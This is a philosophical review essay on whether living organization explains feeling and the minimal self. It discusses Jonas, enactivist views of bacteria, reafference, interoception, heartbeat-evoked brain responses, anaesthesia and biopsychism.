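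They deny that Jonas began by looking inward. In a 1969 essay, he wrote that people don't learn about minds by inspecting their own. To develop an inner life they can inspect, they need dealings with other people, whose inner life they already understand to some extent. Jonas added that animals recognise greed or aggression in one another's eyes, posture and smell, even across species. If he was right, nobody starts with a private self and then projects it outwards.

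Hverven and Netland take their best examples from *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript that Jonas wrote more than a decade before *The Phenomenon of Life* but that was published only in 2016. To find out whether an accident victim is alive, people check for breathing and a heartbeat. They may tickle a motionless lizard with a stalk of grass, or watch a newly planted sapling for some days to see whether it grows. In each case they expect a living thing to do something. Hverven and Netland conclude that people experience other bodies as alive and active before they learn to think of them as mere matter, and that this experience gives meaning to the scientific concept of metabolism.

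This is more plausible than a story about introspection, and it means Jonas doesn't need an argument by analogy. However, all three tests are tests for life. A patient under general anaesthetic would pass the first. Someone can also see that a sapling has grown without knowing whether it feels anything. So even if people directly perceive that something is alive, they need not perceive that it has experience.

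Perception can also be wrong, and Hverven and Netland accept that people sometimes mistake a lifeless thing for a living one. They say a closer look usually settles the matter. That is true of life, because biologists know what else to look for, but they don't know what else would show that bacteria feel. Thompson recalls Lynn Margulis showing him her films of bacteria and other single-celled organisms while arguing that they were sentient, and says he has no difficulty seeing feeling in what bacteria do. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has also considered what bacteria do and how they do it, writes that feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture".

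Watching the films again would not settle this disagreement. Thompson thinks people's background convictions affect what they see. He admits that he can stop seeing bacteria as feeling when he has to ask what best explains their behaviour, and that he can do the same with animals. Theory is also of limited help. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers need to know which organisms are conscious, but to find that out they need a theory that has already passed its tests.

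Jonas's texts don't consistently support Hverven and Netland either, as they acknowledge. A few pages after the lizard example, he wrote that people observe the lizard's movements but not its sensing of the touch, and that they know about sensing from their own case. This is very close to what Barbaras accused him of. Jonas also tended to attribute more inwardness to organisms the more they resembled humans, which Hverven and Netland consider a weakness. Resemblance is a poor guide for bacteria, the most disputed case, because they have little in common with a human body apart from their metabolism.

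### Kee's restriction to sentient creatures

Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, also holds that people perceive other animals as having minds without first inferring it. Kee says this perception is fallible, and that for bodies very unlike our own, such as a robot's or a bacterium's, people may have to fall back on analogy and study the underlying mechanisms. Kee does not think all anthropomorphism is harmful. The primatologist Frans de Waal recommends a "critical anthropomorphism" and suspects that scientists who reject it altogether are uncomfortable with the idea that humans are animals.

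But Kee largely sides with the critics on single cells. Phenomenologists developed their descriptions for beings that have first-person experience. In 2007 Thompson denied that bacteria are sentient but described their "perspective" in phenomenological terms, so he was using the same words in different senses for bacteria and people.

Jonas and Thompson thought the new vocabulary was necessary because a physical and chemical description of a living cell leaves something out. Kee replies that if chemists couldn't reduce what molecules do to physics, they would need concepts of their own, but nobody would conclude that a molecule has a point of view. Similarly, a biologist may need to say that some events are better for a bacterium than others. Chemistry has no terms for this, but saying it doesn't imply that the bacterium experiences those events.

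Kee therefore reserves sense-making, in the phenomenological sense, for sentient creatures, and proposes to start with the animals closest to human beings. One example is Tschego, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied early in the twentieth century. After many failed attempts to reach a banana beyond some bars, she sat down quietly. Her eyes wandered to a little tree lying behind her, and suddenly she seized it, broke off a branch and pulled the banana in. Kee follows Merleau-Ponty in thinking that Tschego had come to see the tree in a new way, and that an observer can't make sense of what she did without taking this into account.

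The proposal avoids projecting anything onto bacteria, but Kee gives up the claim that had drawn enactivists to Jonas, that concepts for describing human experience apply to life as such. Kee accepts breaks in the continuity between life and mind, including one between creatures that feel and creatures that don't, and leaves open where that break falls.

Kee's restriction also means that sense-making can't explain self-awareness. For Kee, a creature must already have minimal, pre-reflective experience to engage in sense-making in the phenomenological sense, and that experience is what a biological account was supposed to explain. Bacteria still have norms, and an explanation of experience might start from those. Kee calls the relation between the purposes of simple organisms and those of sentient ones a crucial and challenging question but doesn't try to answer it.

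Bogotá thinks that enactivists can't make this retreat without weakening their position. If they describe a cell only in terms of its organization and behaviour, their view becomes hard to tell apart from that of Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who say that simple organisms respond selectively to their surroundings but don't make sense of them. Bogotá also finds a gap in the usual enactive argument, which moves from self-production to concern and then to a perspective. Only something that already has a perspective can be concerned about anything, so concern can't be the reason for attributing one. Bogotá's solution is to treat all organisms as subjects in the broadest sense, arguing that biologists rely on a kind of empathy when they first encounter organisms as living. The case for treating bacteria as subjects then depends once again on how bacteria appear to human beings.

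### Inwardness as a condition for understanding metabolism

A defence of Jonas published in 2022 tries to do without perception. Its author points out that Jonas derived purpose and inwardness from an analysis of metabolism, in the argument that runs from the exchange of matter to selection, and didn't simply read them off his own experience. Experience comes in later, when Jonas asks what remains the same while an organism's matter changes. He thought that form alone couldn't be the answer, because a wave or a flame keeps its form too. Something has to keep the form going by its own activity. Jonas called this an internal identity, and held that people have the idea of it only because they experience themselves as acting wholes. The resulting argument is short:

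1. All organisms exist by metabolising.
2. People can understand how anything could exist in this way only by attributing an active, internal identity to it.
3. So people can understand organisms only by attributing such an identity to them.

A biochemist can describe every reaction in a cell without mentioning an internal identity, but according to this defence, that is no longer a description of a living thing that renews itself. Someone who talks about organisms but dismisses their internal identity as a projection is relying on the idea they reject. This is a better reply to Barbaras than an appeal to encounters, because a critic can't answer it by saying that perception is sometimes mistaken.

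The argument depends on the second premise, and enactive theory gives a reason to doubt it. Enactive theorists say that a cell's operational closure is what stays the same. Closure is a matter of form, so Jonas would have considered it insufficient. If it is sufficient, people can understand metabolism without attributing anything further to the organism, and the premise is false.

If closure is not sufficient, somebody has to explain what else makes the organism a single thing that acts. The 2022 defence concedes that Jonas never explained how an internal identity comes about, and that critics are justified in remaining sceptical, at least in a scientific context, until someone does. Its author hopes that enactive theory might provide the explanation. But enactive theorists define autonomy and adaptivity without mentioning feeling. If these two properties fully explained organic identity,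 there would be less reason to think of that identity as inward.

An organism might also have an internal identity without having experience. To connect the two, Jonas relied on the claim that selection requires inwardness, the weakest step in his argument from metabolism. In *Organism and Freedom* he supported this claim with the example of a lizard that runs when a grass stalk touches it. He reasoned that the touch must matter to the lizard, or it would have no cause to move. But we can also explain the movement by how the lizard's nerves control its muscles.

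### Can a condition on our understanding show that a cell feels?

Even if the second premise is true, and nobody can understand a cell without attributing some inner life to it, it doesn't follow that the cell has any. Similarly, people may be unable to plan without assuming that the future will resemble the past, but the future may still turn out differently. The 2022 defence doesn't make this inference. Its author argues that denying inwardness to simple organisms may be less coherent than it seems, but doesn't claim to have shown that they have it.

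Kee replies to De Jesus that phenomenologists can reject the contrast between how people have to understand organisms and what organisms are in themselves, because it comes from Kant's theory of knowledge, which they don't share. The reply has some force when the question is whether a bacterium is an individual. Perhaps all it takes for a bacterium to be an individual is that the best way of understanding it implies that it is one.

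Feeling is a harder case. If a bacterium feels something, then there is a way things are for the bacterium, regardless of how human beings have to think about it. Similarly, a patient could be in pain even if doctors had every reason to regard them as unconscious. Phenomenologists have particular reason to accept this, because they insist that an experience is present to the one who has it in a way it is to nobody else. The more they emphasize this, the less they can conclude about a cell from an argument about observers.

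Thompson came to a similar view of what the argument can show. In 2022 he still thought that anyone who accepts the phenomenological critique of scientific naturalism (roughly, the view that the methods of natural science set the terms for understanding life) could use it. But he called it a "meta-argument" about what makes life intelligible prior to science, and said that it "does not address, let alone answer" scientific questions, such as whether swimming bacteria sense their own movement as such, and whether what they sense feels pleasant or unpleasant to them. The first question bears directly on self-awareness, since Thompson thinks that a cell able to sense its surroundings as distinct from itself might also sense itself moving. The fact that the people studying bacteria are themselves alive doesn't settle whether any cell does so.

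## 2011 to 2026: bodily signals as a proposed bridge to the minimal self

In Thompson's argument from sensed movement, the woman looking at a mug has to distinguish changes she causes by moving from changes in the mug itself. From 2011 on, several research groups proposed that this kind of process, or the brain's monitoring of the heart and other organs, connects the living body to the minimal self. Unlike Jonas, they named mechanisms that other researchers could look for and measure.

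A mechanism of this sort could explain how an organism distinguishes itself from everything else. It could also vary with what people report about themselves, which would be evidence that it is related to self-experience. But neither finding would explain why there is any feeling at all, and if Zahavi is right, an explanation of the minimal self must explain that.

### Telling one's own movements from outside events

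In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt introduced the term *reafference* for changes in sensory input caused by an animal's own actions. Changes with an outside cause are called exafference. In their model, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and compares the copy with what the senses then register. The changes that the command accounts for come from the animal's own action, and the rest carry information about the world.

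In *Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience* (2011), Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues built an account of self-experience on this comparison. The colleagues included Thompson and Legrand, whose proposal about intention and movement Thompson had cited in 2005. Brain-imaging studies of the self had mostly asked volunteers to judge their own personalities or recognise their own faces. Such tasks concern what William James called the "Me", the self as something a person thinks about or looks at. Christoff and colleagues wanted to explain the "I", the self as the one who perceives and acts. They call a process self-specifying if it specifies the "I" by functionally distinguishing self from non-self, which it can do without representing the self.

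Christoff and colleagues give the example of biting into a lemon. The experience has a content (the acid taste), a mode (tasting rather than seeing), and a perspective (this person is the one tasting). They attribute the perspective to the process that links the command to bite with the taste that follows.

They find similar loops elsewhere, including in the regulation of the body's interior. Signals about the body's internal state reach the brainstem and other areas, which send back commands that keep vital quantities within narrow limits. This loop connects their account to the enactive theory of life because it is one way an animal achieves adaptivity.

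The control of attention may involve another loop. When someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, one part of the brain detects the conflict between word and ink, and another strengthens attention to the ink, which reduces the conflict. The brain could then distinguish changes due to its own effort from changes in the stimulus. Christoff and colleagues therefore expect demanding tasks to strengthen the experience of being an agent, whereas other researchers had concluded that such tasks suppress self-experience.

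The comparison explains how a nervous system can distinguish what the animal did from what happened to it, but mineness doesn't depend on that distinction. When someone hears their own cough and then a knock at the door, the sound of the cough is reafferent and the sound of the knock is exafferent, yet hearing the knock is just as much their own experience.

Christoff and colleagues could answer that the perspective comes from the loop as a whole, because a creature that keeps sorting its sensations in this way has a standpoint from which it hears both the cough and the knock. But "perspective" is then as ambiguous as Weber and Varela's "subjective". If it means a way of organizing information, the robot circling a mug with its camera has one too. If it means a perspective that someone experiences, the comparison explains at most why the lemon's taste seems to result from the bite, because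 the example starts with a person who already tastes something.

They also leave open whether every conscious process is self-specifying. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity passing back and forth between visual areas is enough for brief awareness. In their model, such activity specifies a self only if it is linked to a command and its consequences. If Lamme is right and the link is sometimes missing, some experiences lack self-specification. By Zahavi's definition, those experiences would still have a minimal self, so something other than self-specification would have to explain it.

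### Reafference before brains

Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that almost any creature that can both sense and act will affect its own senses, even a bacterium swimming in a sugar gradient. Sponges and *Trichoplax*, a disc-shaped animal about a millimetre across, have no neurons, but both can sense. Sponges use sensory cilia to track the water flowing through their bodies. *Trichoplax* has cells around its edge that each contain a tiny crystal, which shifts when the animal tilts, and individuals without these cells can't climb a slope.

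Jékely and colleagues think reafference helped turn clumps of cells into animals. A single cell is small enough to coordinate its activity within its one membrane, but a body of many cells has to coordinate its parts before it can act as a whole. They call the organization that makes this possible the "body-self", which includes movement, sensing and a body shape that links the two. For example, a jellyfish has gravity sensors spaced around the rim of its bell, so it can detect a tilt in any direction and right itself. The body-self comes in degrees, and animals without nervous systems can have a partial one.

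Circuits that track an animal's own commands seem to have evolved later. Biologists have found them in roundworms, arthropods and vertebrates, but so far not in jellyfish, comb jellies or sponges. Jékely and colleagues suggest that an animal with only a few routine movements may not need them. In animals that have these circuits, the nervous system actively marks the difference between self and other, and Jékely and colleagues say such animals have a self "in a richer sense".

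Thompson claims that a nervous system gives an animal a second kind of self. The account by Jékely and colleagues suggests how such a self could have developed in stages from simpler forms of coordination. But they describe the body-self as more basic than the conscious human self, and they don't claim that having a body-self feels like anything.

*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* makes the stronger claim that sensing becomes feeling only when a copy of a motor command can act on the signal from a sensory neuron. This requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron, so bacteria would feel nothing, even though their own movements change what they sense. The proposal usefully identifies where in evolution feeling might have begun. But an engineer could build an equivalent circuit from a few electronic parts, and the wiring doesn't explain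 why combining the two signals should produce a feeling.

Accounts based on movement also have trouble explaining locked-in patients. *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention* (Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues, 2017) notes that these patients are conscious even though they are fully paralysed and get no feedback from movement. A defender could say that a brain organized by years of movement keeps its perspective after movement stops. Alternatively, the relevant signals might come from inside the body, where regulation continues during paralysis.

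### Predicting and controlling the body's interior

*Interoception* is the sensing of the body's internal state, including its heartbeat, temperature and need for food. In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) argue that the experience of being an embodied self is based on interoception. They work within predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make the signals match it.

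Seth's earlier paper *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood* applies this idea to someone whose blood sugar drops. In this account, the mismatch between expected and actual signals changes the brain's expectations, and the person feels hungry for something sweet. The brain doesn't expect this hunger to last. It can remove the mismatch by having the body break down stored fat, or the person can find something sugary and eat it.

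Seth and Tsakiris call this process "instrumental interoceptive inference". Its main purpose is to regulate the body, often by anticipating a need before it becomes urgent, which physiologists call allostasis. They use it to explain why bodily selfhood doesn't resemble the experience of an object and why it seems stable over time. A brain that predicts blood sugar to keep it steady doesn't need to represent something with a shape and a location, and the quantities it regulates can't change very much if the person is to survive.

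In Nautilus' *We Are Beast Machines*, Seth writes that people are conscious selves because they are "beast machines". He says experiences of being oneself emerge from how the brain predicts and controls the body's internal state. His conclusion reverses that of René Descartes, who, on the usual reading, thought of animals as beast machines without conscious selves.

This proposal is closer than the sensorimotor ones to what enactive philosophers had been looking for, because it traces an animal's bodily self-awareness to its efforts to stay alive. But it doesn't rely directly on self-production. Liver cells make their own parts whether or not the brain predicts anything about them. If the proposal is right, adaptive regulation by a nervous system explains the bodily self, and self-production contributes by keeping the cells that do the regulating alive.

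It is also unclear why regulation should involve feeling. Some insulin pumps forecast a diabetic's blood sugar and adjust the dose in advance, but people don't think these pumps feel hunger. Seth and Tsakiris could reply that the pump's own existence isn't at stake, but, as with the cell and the thermostat, that shows only whose norms the regulation follows, not why it would involve feeling.

*I sync, therefore I am* (Young, Ericson and Schooler, 2026) quotes a patient from William James who knew that he had a heart but hardly felt it beat, and who didn't feel himself breathe. "I do not feel myself alive," he said. The paper cites such disturbances as evidence that bodily states are a necessary component of conscious states. The case suggests that interoception contributes a great deal to ordinary experience, but it also makes it harder to equate bodily feeling with the minimal self. The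 man reported this lack of feeling as his own, so by Zahavi's thin definition his minimal self was intact. He may have lost the feeling of being alive while keeping the first-personal character of experience.

Cea raises a more direct objection in *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026). The nervous system keeps anticipating the body's needs during dreamless sleep, when the sleeper presumably feels nothing. So Seth and Tsakiris haven't distinguished the regulation that keeps people alive from the regulation that gives them the feeling of being a body. The paper proposes that in the conscious kind, the brain also adjusts, moment by moment, how much weight it gives to errors in its interoceptive predictions, and has a model of itself that extends into the future and covers what would happen if it acted differently.

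These additions could help researchers find out which forms of regulation accompany feeling, but they don't explain why adjusting weights and modelling possible futures should feel like anything. They also move part of the explanation from regulation itself to the added processes. If a sleeping body and a waking body both regulate themselves but only one feels, regulation alone can't explain the difference.

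### Heartbeats and the sight of a faint pattern

Tallon-Baudry and colleagues propose a different role for interoception. The heart and stomach generate their own electrical rhythms and constantly send signals to the brain. In their account, the brain uses this input to define the organism as a single entity. The input would provide a frame of reference centred on the organism, from which a first-person perspective could develop. People don't have to feel their heart or stomach for this to work, and the signals don't have to indicate any change in the body.

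Researchers test the proposed link between bodily signals and the minimal self by measuring heartbeat-evoked responses. They record brain activity, align the recordings to each heartbeat and average them, so that activity unrelated to the heart mostly cancels out. After correcting for the heart's own electrical signal, they are left with the brain's response to the heartbeat.

In 2014 the group asked 17 people to watch a mark on a screen. The mark turned red to signal the start of a trial, and after a varying delay a striped pattern sometimes appeared, so faint that people saw it on some trials and missed it on others. They then reported whether it had been there. When there was no pattern, they reported one on only 2.6% of trials. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to record the brain's responses to heartbeats before the pattern appeared.

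These responses were larger before people saw the pattern than before they missed it. The difference came from an area at the front of the brain near the midline and another in the right parietal lobe. It corresponded to a change of 5 to 10 percentage points in the detection rate and an 8% increase in sensitivity, meaning how well people distinguished a pattern from a blank screen. People weren't simply more willing to answer yes. In the group's earlier experiments, directing attention to part of the screen had changed detection by 9 percentage points in one and sensitivity by 6% in another.

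The researchers found no accompanying difference in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing or pupil size, so a general change in alertness is an unlikely explanation. They also do not think people were attending to their own bodies, because this should have made them miss the pattern more often. They conclude that the response relates to the "I" in "I have seen the stimulus".

The result shows a surprising connection between the heart and vision, but the interpretation goes well beyond it. A person who misses the pattern still experiences seeing the red mark and the blank screen, so their first-person perspective hasn't gone away. They just didn't detect one faint object. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues could say that the perspective sometimes weakens without disappearing, but then people's experience of the red mark should weaken too, and the task didn't measure that.

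### Heartbeats and self-related thought

A second experiment measured self-experience more directly. In *Neural Responses to Heartbeats in the Default Network Encode the Self*, Babo-Rebelo, Richter and Tallon-Baudry (2016) asked 20 people to let their minds wander while looking at a dot, and analysed data from 16 of them. After 13.5 to 30 seconds, a visual signal interrupted them and they rated the thought they had just been having. Each person rated 80 thoughts.

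One scale measured the "I", or how far the person was the one acting, feeling or perceiving in the thought. The other measured the "Me", or how far the thought was about the person. "I'll go to the bakery because there is no more bread" scores high on "I" and low on "Me", since the thinker is the one acting but the thought is about bread. "He likes me" scores low on "I" and high on "Me", and "It's raining" scores low on both. People also rated how pleasant each thought was and whether it concerned the past, the present or the future.

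The brain's response to the two heartbeats before the interruption differed between thoughts with high and low "I" ratings. This difference appeared in the ventral precuneus, towards the back of the brain, about 0.3 seconds after the T peak, a point in the heart's electrical cycle. For "Me" ratings, the difference came earlier and further forward, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. After correction for multiple comparisons, differences this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for "I" and 1% for "Me". The researchers found no such difference for pleasantness or time. The effects disappeared when they shuffled the heartbeat timings between trials, which suggests that the effects were tied to the heartbeat.

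The two ratings were strongly correlated, and only a quarter of thoughts were high on one scale and low on the other. When the researchers combined the ratings into a single measure of self-relatedness, they found no significant difference in the heartbeat responses. They take this as a sign that the brain handles the "I" and the "Me" separately. They may be right, but a sample of 16 is small for separating two such closely related measures.

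The group has reported supporting results. Babo-Rebelo, Wolpert and colleagues' *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self* (2016) found a similar relation using electrodes inside the brains of two epilepsy patients. *Neural responses to heartbeats distinguish self from other during imagination* found that neural responses to heartbeats also differed between imagining oneself and imagining a friend in a scene.

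In these experiments, brain responses to heartbeats correlate with people's reports about the place of the self in their thoughts. But the "I" scale doesn't measure the minimal self. On Zahavi's account, someone who thinks "It's raining" is aware of the thought as their own just as much as someone who thinks "I am thirsty". Tallon-Baudry and colleagues seem to agree in part, because they say a pre-reflective self is always present in conscious life and varies only in how pronounced it is.

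In the precuneus, the researchers detected a response to heartbeats during thoughts with high "I" ratings but not during thoughts with low ones. This is a problem for their theory, because if the response produced the first-person perspective, a low-rated thought such as "It's raining" should lack one. The problem isn't decisive, since a statistical test didn't settle whether the response was absent or just too weak to detect, and other regions may also respond. But the result suggests that the responses are related to what people think about, or to their role in it, and not to their experience of the thoughts as their own.

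### Newer and conflicting results

*Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* found that people were less likely to report a weak touch after a larger brain response to the heartbeat. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger response meant a stronger perceiving self, which should help people perceive through other senses as well as vision. People became more cautious about saying they felt something, whereas in the visual experiment the heartbeat response was associated with sensitivity and not with caution. The touch study links the effect to fluctuations in attention to the body, an explanation that Tallon-Baudry and colleagues had rejected for vision.

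Other effects of the heartbeat on vision also vary in direction. *The Mind From Within*, a review from August 2026, reports that people have more trouble detecting images that flash in time with their heartbeat, and that this effect disappears after damage to the front part of the insula, a region involved in interoception. In *Cardiac afferent signals can facilitate visual dominance in binocular rivalry*, signals from the heart could instead help an image become dominant when each eye saw a different one. These experiments varied when an image appeared relative to the heartbeat, not how strongly the brain responded to the beat, so they don't contradict the 2014 result. But they make it unlikely that signals from the heart have one general effect on conscious perception.

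Emotional arousal might also explain the results on self-related thought. *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal* (Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 51 adults whose minds were wandering, the brain's response to the heartbeat varied with how aroused they said they felt. Thoughts about oneself may often be more arousing than thoughts about the weather. The 2016 experiment found no difference in bodily signs of arousal, but its participants didn't report how aroused they felt. The imagination study counts against this explanation, since its difference between self and friend didn't depend on how arousing the scene was.

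Researchers have also connected the brain's responses to heartbeats with the sense of owning a body. In a full-body illusion, people watch someone stroke a virtual body while they feel strokes on their own, and some come to identify with the virtual body. According to *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses*, the response to heartbeats varies with the strength of this identification. But people in the illusion are mistaken only about which body is theirs and don't doubt who is having the experience, so the sense of body ownership can change without a change in the minimal self.

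A review from November 2026, *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, concludes that sensitivity to the heartbeat is linked "in some way" to self-awareness, which is a fair description of the evidence. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge that their own findings are correlational and explain why causal evidence is hard to get. Signals from the heart reach the brain by several routes, most of which also carry commands in the other direction, so an operation or injury is unlikely to cut off only the incoming signals. They suggest looking for the mechanism that combines visual and bodily information and disrupting it briefly with magnetic stimulation. Such an experiment could show that the brain's monitoring of the heart contributes to conscious vision, but it would not explain why vision is conscious.

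### The argument from general anaesthesia

If self-production were enough for self-awareness, people would remain self-aware for as long as their bodies went on producing themselves. General anaesthesia seems to show that they don't. During an operation, a patient's cells keep making proteins and repairing their membranes, and the liver breaks down drugs. Yet the patient doesn't react to the surgeon and usually remembers nothing afterwards. The argument against the sufficiency claim is as follows:

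1. An anaesthetised patient is still autopoietic and still regulates much of the body's chemistry.
2. The patient isn't aware of anything.
3. So being autopoietic and adaptive isn't enough for awareness.

One could object that the patient is no longer adaptive in the relevant way. A ventilator often does the breathing, an anaesthetist corrects the blood pressure, and the patient can't pull away from the knife. The loop between sensing and moving, which Thompson considers the basis of an animal's selfhood, has largely stopped. Only part of this objection applies to dreamless sleep, because sleepers breathe and regulate their temperature without help, though they too have mostly stopped interacting with the world.

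The patient's individual cells still regulate themselves, whether or not the patient as a whole does. Someone who believes that all cells are sentient could say that they go on feeling while the patient feels nothing. But a person's experience would then require more than being made of living, feeling cells, and explaining the person's minimal self would require identifying what else is needed.

The argument also concerns only present awareness. Sentience in Thompson's sense is a capacity, and people can have a capacity without using it. A French speaker under anaesthesia, for example, still has the ability to speak French. Similarly, the patient may still be a sentient being who is not feeling anything at the time, so the argument does not refute the claim that all organisms are sentient.

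The reply is weaker as a defence of the claim that self-production explains self-awareness. Zahavi's minimal self is a feature of experiences that people actually have, and an unused capacity for experience has no first-personal character. If living organization provides only the capacity, something else must determine when experience occurs. Anaesthetic drugs interfere with that other factor while self-production continues.

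This reply is also harder to give about a body that has permanently lost the capacity to feel. After the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, a ventilator can sometimes keep the heart beating for weeks, and wounds may still heal. Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether such a body is a living organism or only a collection of living parts. If it is an organism, being alive isn't enough even for the capacity to feel.

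Theorists who base the self on bodily signals can accept much of this. The heart still beats under anaesthesia, but what matters for Tallon-Baudry and colleagues is how the brain monitors it. Young and colleagues report that brain responses to heartbeats weaken as sleep deepens, as this view implies. This evidence is limited, because much else in the brain also changes during sleep, and it favours explaining self-awareness by what the brain does with bodily signals rather than by the body's self-production.

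The premise that the patient isn't aware of anything is also open to doubt. An aware patient may fail to respond because a drug has paralysed their muscles, and may fail to remember because a drug has impaired their memory. Anaesthetists sometimes use a cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm, and some patients then squeeze a hand when asked, though they recall nothing later. One might go further and suggest that a bare feeling of being alive, too faint to guide behaviour or leave a memory, persists as long as the body lives. The minimal self would then survive anaesthesia even if perception and thought did not.

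The hand-squeezing patients don't support this suggestion. They hear and understand a request, so they have much more than a bare feeling, and their brains still do a good deal of what waking brains do. To support the suggestion, researchers would need a way to distinguish a very faint feeling from no feeling in people who neither respond nor remember. Without one, anaesthesia can't conclusively refute the sufficiency claim. But the suggestion is no reason to accept the claim either, because the main reason to think that a deeply anaesthetised patient feels something is a prior belief that every living body does.

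## 2022 to 2026: Thompson's admission that a gap remains, and those who deny it

In 1892 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel coined the word *biopsychism* for the belief that all organisms can feel. He contrasted it with panpsychism, the view that all matter feels, and with zoopsychism, a term Thompson uses for the view that only animals feel. In a 2018 conference abstract, *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, Thompson defined biopsychism as the claim that all and only living systems are sentient. By 2022 he had set aside the "only" and asked whether anything that meets the enactive definition of life must be able to feel, or at least probably can.

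Thompson concluded that a "conceptual and inferential gap" remains between responding to what is good or bad for one's survival and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. But he also found the case for limiting feeling to animals inconclusive.

### From responding to feeling

Thompson wrote out the argument that an enactive philosopher would probably use to defend biopsychism:

1. A system that is autonomous and adaptive engages in sense-making. It responds differently to events that are good and bad for it.
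2. A living cell, which produces itself and regulates itself adaptively, is the simplest molecular example of such a system.
3. Sense-making implies motivation and affect. The system feels drawn to some things and repelled by others, and these feelings are positive or negative.
4. So nothing can engage in sense-making without motivation and affect.
5. So every adaptive, autonomous system has motivation and affect, and is therefore sentient.

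Anyone who accepts the enactive theory of life already accepts the first two premises. Thompson calls the third the "crucial but problematic" step. If it were true, the argument might lead all the way to self-awareness. Thompson suggests that feeling one's surroundings as good or bad consists of changes in an underlying feeling of being alive, so an organism that felt its surroundings this way would feel itself in doing so.

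Human purposes usually come with feelings. Someone looking for lunch, for example, feels hungry and is drawn by the smell of bread. This makes the third premise tempting, but it doesn't show that having a purpose *requires* feeling anything. The premise would be true by definition if "good for the cell" meant "pleasant to the cell", but enactive theorists define what is good for a cell as what helps it survive.

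A defender could instead argue that feeling best explains what cells do, but biologists seem able to explain sense-making without appealing to feeling. By Thompson's test, then, a bacterium's behaviour is no evidence that it feels.

This is a demanding test. A physiologist might also explain why a person flinches without mentioning pain, but nobody concludes that the person feels nothing, because people know pain from their own case and can tell one another about it. Biopsychists have no comparable evidence about bacteria, so their view depends much more on support from behaviour.

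### Immune systems and insect colonies

The argument has another problem even if the third premise is true. It derives sense-making from autonomy, and cells may not be the only autonomous systems. Thompson mentions immune systems and insect colonies, which people don't usually think of as sentient individuals. He concludes that if all organisms are sentient, something besides autonomy and sense-making must make them so.

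A defender could add self-production as a condition and say that a system feels only if it also makes its own molecules and boundary. But Weber and Varela denied that an animal is an autopoietic unit in the way its cells are, so on their view this condition would rule out feeling in a dog but not in its cells. If the defender relaxes the condition to include systems made of self-producing cells, the dog qualifies, but so do its immune system and the ant colony.

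To exclude those, the defender would have to explain what makes a dog a single subject, and Thompson's own account of animal selfhood suggests that it is the nervous system rather than self-production.

### Why Thompson withdrew his case for zoopsychism

In 2022 Thompson explained why he had given up his three reasons for limiting sentience to animals with nervous systems. Those reasons concerned the ability to form intentions, pre-reflective self-awareness and the body's unconscious self-regulation.

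He now thinks the requirement about intentions rests on a confusion between having a feeling and being able to recognise it as one's own. A newborn with colic, for example, may be in pain without being able to think of the pain as its own. Anyone who believes the two always go together needs a separate argument for that.

He also thinks his point about unconscious regulation failed to distinguish cells that live alone from cells in a body. A gut cell might feel nothing because it has become part of a larger organism, while an amoeba does feel something.

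Thompson's change of mind about pre-reflective self-awareness matters most for this report. He now objects that when he appealed to the nervous system, he ignored whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement. If it does, one can ask whether that sensing includes a feeling of being alive.

Thompson only raises the question. In the same paper he argues that a bacterium could register the effects of its own movements without feeling anything, so the withdrawal merely removes a reason to deny that cells are self-aware. He sounds more sympathetic in *What is Mind?*, an essay for general readers. There he calls it "not unreasonable" to think that sense-making and sentience go together, and says that limiting sentience to animals with brains is a working assumption.

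### The case for feeling cells

Margulis had fewer doubts, writing with Dorion Sagan in 1995 that "every autopoietic cell is conscious". They reasoned that consciousness in its simplest form is awareness of the outside world. Bacteria do detect things outside themselves, including chemicals that other bacteria release, but if "awareness" means detecting and responding, a bacterium can have it without feeling anything. If the word includes feeling, Thompson says, Margulis and Sagan were stating a conviction without arguing for it.

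A bacterium distinguishes the shapes of molecules outside its membrane and propels itself through the water. Sheets-Johnstone argued that in moving itself, the bacterium is aware of itself as well as of its surroundings. If she were right, bacteria would have a simple form of pre-reflective self-awareness. But her evidence concerns how bacteria are built and what they do. Thompson asks why it should indicate that a bacterium feels itself move, when it could equally indicate an agent that feels nothing.

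In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious case. Their Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) theory holds that all living organisms, and nothing else, are conscious and self-aware. They even say that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" to cooperate with the others, which is far more than pre-reflective self-awareness.

Reber and colleagues treat "consciousness", "sentience" and "cognition" as loose synonyms. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Cell consciousness* that something can process information without having feelings. This objection is serious because Thompson's third premise leaves unexplained whether cognition brings feeling with it, and treating the words as synonyms doesn't settle the question.

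Reber and Baluška do have an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of words. They say that behaviour without sentience could only be fixed and reflex-like, and that the earliest organisms could not have coped with a changing environment that way. *Debunking a myth* (2020) replies that cells can adjust in complex ways without being conscious. Bacteria, for example, vary the resources they put into swimming according to how much they are likely to gain from it in their environment.

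According to Robinson and colleagues, a few chemical reactions account for how a bacterium steers, and fairly simple equations describe them, "leaving no place for consciousness". They are right that the explanation doesn't need consciousness, but the equations don't rule it out. If neuroscientists had equations for every neuron in a person's brain, it wouldn't follow that the person felt nothing.

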